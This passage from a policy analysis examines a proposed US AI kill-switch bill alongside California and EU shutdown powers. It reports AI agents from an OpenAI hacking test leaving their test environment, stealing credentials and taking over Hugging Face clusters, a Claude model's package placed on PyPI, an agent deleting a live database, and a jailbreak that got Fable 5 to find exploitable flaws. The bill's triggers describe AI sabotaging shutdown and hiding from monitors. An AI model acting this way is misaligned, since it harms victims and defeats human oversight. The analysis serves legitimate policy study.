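- runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- offers it to others, for example as a hosted service;
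- earned at least $500 million from it, together with affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

This bill counts only a company's revenue from the technology, whereas the state laws on frontier AI count all of its revenue. Read literally, the bill could leave out a model in its first year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. CISA could close this gap when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do within 90 days and then every year. The definition of covered companies also includes some that build products on another developer's model, though they could switch off only their own products.

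CISA would have to require covered companies to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. The list does not mention training, which OpenAI also had to stop in July.

CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to take milder measures, such as slowing the system down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only obliges CISA to consider this graduated framework, although the sponsors' summary says the bill establishes it.

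### Triggers, challenges and penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
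- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights. None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

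The government could order a shutdown before anyone was hurt, because three of the four triggers require no damage. A credible risk of an incident would not be enough, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it would let the government act on such a risk. The bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare.

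The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. Anadolu Agency points out that officials would have no direct access to a developer's servers and no universal shutdown switch.

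A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no rule for when the Secretary must lift one.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models takes about 15 days to earn $20 million. A company that earns $50 billion a year from them earns about $137 million a day, so it could lose more by obeying a full shutdown than by paying the fine. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, which would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

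As of 26 November, the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority.

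President Trump may still be an obstacle. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself. Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, based on the seat counts in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

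### Shutdown powers in California and Europe

| Power | Who could act | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident outside testing | In committee |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer, or a court | No specific trigger for a shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control | Would need a new law |
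| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | In force since August 2026 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training and any copies or modified versions the developer controlled. The state attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

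*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face were among the companies that publicly criticised SB 1047. Critics called some of the bill's requirements technically infeasible. A state expert report in June 2025 did not mention a kill switch.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom revived the idea in a September order to state agencies, Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown and require developers to have independently verified procedures for carrying one out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

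According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of the danger and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed it. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate afterwards.

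CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as a backstop for cases where companies refuse to contain a system. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the power would also apply when a company was unable to act. Developers would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

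These proposals improve on the federal bill because they would let officials act on an imminent danger and would require any order to end. They are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". A state shutdown power could have effects well beyond California, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

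The European power is less suited to emergencies. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores the request risks the same fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

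A developer could withdraw a model from the European market but keep running it elsewhere, and its agents could still reach European servers over the internet. Article 93 would also be poorly suited to an internal model that nobody in Europe can buy.

### The export directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic says the government imposed the controls after learning of this workaround, according to a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

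The directive restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic made the models available again.

The episode shows that the government can already force a commercial model offline, at least when the developer cooperates, and that a limited order can become a full shutdown if the company hasn't built a way to comply more narrowly. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act would have the same weakness. For example, an order to disable one capability is useful only if the developer can disable it separately.

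An export rule is a poor tool for stopping a misbehaving agent, though, because it controls who may have a technology, regardless of what the technology is doing. American employees at Anthropic could presumably have kept running the models under this directive, and most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened in developers' own tests.

Lieu's office calls the use of export law awkward and presents the episode as a reason for a dedicated power. But his bill might not have applied, because none of its four triggers covers weak safeguards. Amazon's researchers found that people could misuse Fable 5, not that the model was pursuing a goal of its own or hiding from a monitor.

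### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill also addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast question this because the attack began in a test.

The answer depends on when a test ends. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The agents were on the open internet from 8 July and were running commands on another company's machines from 11 July. The Secretary could therefore argue that this part of the attack happened outside the test. OpenAI could reply that the whole run was "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define.

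Developers need some exemption, because they could hardly study dangerous behaviour if each example of it in a sealed test exposed them to a shutdown order. Congress could limit the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment. Orders could then still cover the attack on Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5's package on PyPI, since both went outside it.

Broadband Breakfast raises a second doubt, that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model. But the bill may cover internal models too. It defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power, and the requirement to offer a system to others appears only in the definition of a covered company. If OpenAI qualified as a covered company through its commercial models, the Secretary could argue that an order may extend to its internal ones. A court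 might disagree, so a bill prompted partly by this incident should state explicitly that it covers internal models.

### Companies that don't stop in time

The argument for stop orders has four premises: a company might not stop in time, the government can recognise the emergency, the company can carry out the order, and stopping does less harm than continuing.

Supporters rely heavily on the first premise. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that a developer can shut down a system that escapes human control. OpenAI's decisions to let its hacking test continue on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July support that premise.

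But the people making decisions at OpenAI lacked information, and an official relying on them would have lacked it too. OpenAI did not refuse to stop, and it started ending the runs on 19 July, before it knew about the connection to Hugging Face. Anthropic halted its own hacking evaluations as soon as it found a possible problem.

In the known cases of 2026, therefore, no developer understood that there was an emergency and insisted on continuing, which is the situation where an order would help most. Such a case could still arise, because withdrawing a popular product would cost a developer far more than it cost OpenAI to shut down an internal model with no paying customers.

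### Recognising the emergency

The Hugging Face attack suggests that the government might not know whom to order to shut down. Nobody linked the agents to OpenAI until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. During the attack, the FBI could at most have learned that an unknown intruder was using stolen credentials, so even an official with full legal power to stop OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to call OpenAI.

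The bill's reporting rule would not have solved this, because it would give a company 15 days to report after becoming aware of a covered incident. If the period had started on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents already had administrative access to several of Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI might also have decided that no report was due, since the activity came from a test. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would have been much more useful, provided it covered what OpenAI knew at that stage.

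The June directive is better evidence for this premise. Outside researchers found a problem in a model that customers could use, and the government learned of it and acted. If the model were internal, officials would depend on the developer, a victim or an evaluator working inside the company to tell them about a problem. Even then, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before issuing an order.

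### Carrying out the order

If a government orders a shutdown, a company can stop only the activity it can find. In July, OpenAI was still finding and stopping work related to its internal model days after staff had reported that all of it was shut down. Had the company been under a stop order, it might have confirmed in good faith that it had complied when it had not.

This supports the least dramatic part of the bill, the duty to maintain a working shutdown capability. California's recommendations would add regular tests of it. The federal bill provides for an audit after a shutdown order but does not require a drill beforehand.

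Compliance would also do nothing about stolen credentials or about programs that agents had left on other companies' machines. The federal order would go only to the company at issue, not to cloud providers, registries or victims. California's plan to involve cloud providers in advance could help, but only with machines those providers control.

### Comparing the harm

Stopping OpenAI's internal model was clearly less harmful than letting it run, because the interruption delayed research, while the agents were taking another company's credentials and code. The case for stopping GPT-5.6 Sol was much weaker, because it powered few of the agents in the attack and many people outside OpenAI were using it for ordinary work.

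Comparing the harm a shutdown causes with the harm it prevents is harder when the danger is only a possibility. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, but nobody has shown how many attacks the suspension prevented. An official deciding whether to stop a model might prefer to do so, because people would blame the official for a preventable attack but might never learn that a shutdown had been unnecessary. California's proposal to require the least restrictive measure would partly counter that tendency.

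### Objections to stop orders

The bill's triggers are vague because it sets no minimum level of harm for a loss-of-control scenario and does not define "high-stakes context". The PocketOS agent deleted a live database while doing a routine task. Homeland Security could arguably treat that deletion as the pursuit of an unintended goal, although a full shutdown of Claude Opus 4.6 would be grossly disproportionate.

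The sponsors respond that the graduated response would match the severity of the incident. That would limit what an order could demand, but companies still would not know when to expect one. Roll Call reports that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text directs CISA to update only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress would probably have to narrow the triggers itself.

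Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, present a more basic problem. According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. The federal bill directs CISA to consider how a developer makes its weights available, but does not say how this should affect CISA's decisions. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who supports the bill, calls it a step in the right direction and says more work is needed, but the statements released with the bill do not address open-weight models directly. This problem is a good reason not to expect too much from the bill, but a weaker reason to reject it, since the best-documented attacks of 2026 came from models whose developers controlled the weights.

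TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could also cut off businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses this. CISA would have to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure, companies might have to provide a fallback, and users would be told of an order where practicable. An earlier version of the model is a reasonable fallback for a chatbot, but it may share the fault that led to the order. An online shop or hospital would be safer with a tested alternative from another developer.

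Political misuse is a more serious objection. The president can dismiss a Secretary, who could use a vague trigger against a company the president disliked. The company could lose a week of business before the Secretary had to answer its first appeal, and a disputed order does not expire automatically. California's power could raise similar suspicions. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in the same week and describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender.

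The sponsors' statements do not directly address misuse, though the bill provides for a report to Congress and court review. One could also reply, based on Lieu's remark about export law, that the government can already force models offline and a dedicated law would at least set out a process. That is a fair point, but the bill leaves the export powers in place, so an administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could use those powers instead. A short expiry date, with a judge's approval required for any extension, would be a stronger protection.

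Opponents of regulation worry that restrictions would help China. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, opposes a general pause in AI development for this reason but supports a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu argues that the bill would not dictate how companies build their models. Both treat stopping a dangerous system as compatible with developing new ones quickly.

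Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network goes further, predicting that developers with reliable shutdown controls will release products faster and win more customers. He gives no evidence for this. A company that earns $500 million from its models should be able to afford to maintain the controls, and OpenAI was already building some of them for its own use. Uncertainty may cost more, because after June a foreign customer choosing between an American and a Chinese model could reasonably ask whether Washington might switch off the American one.
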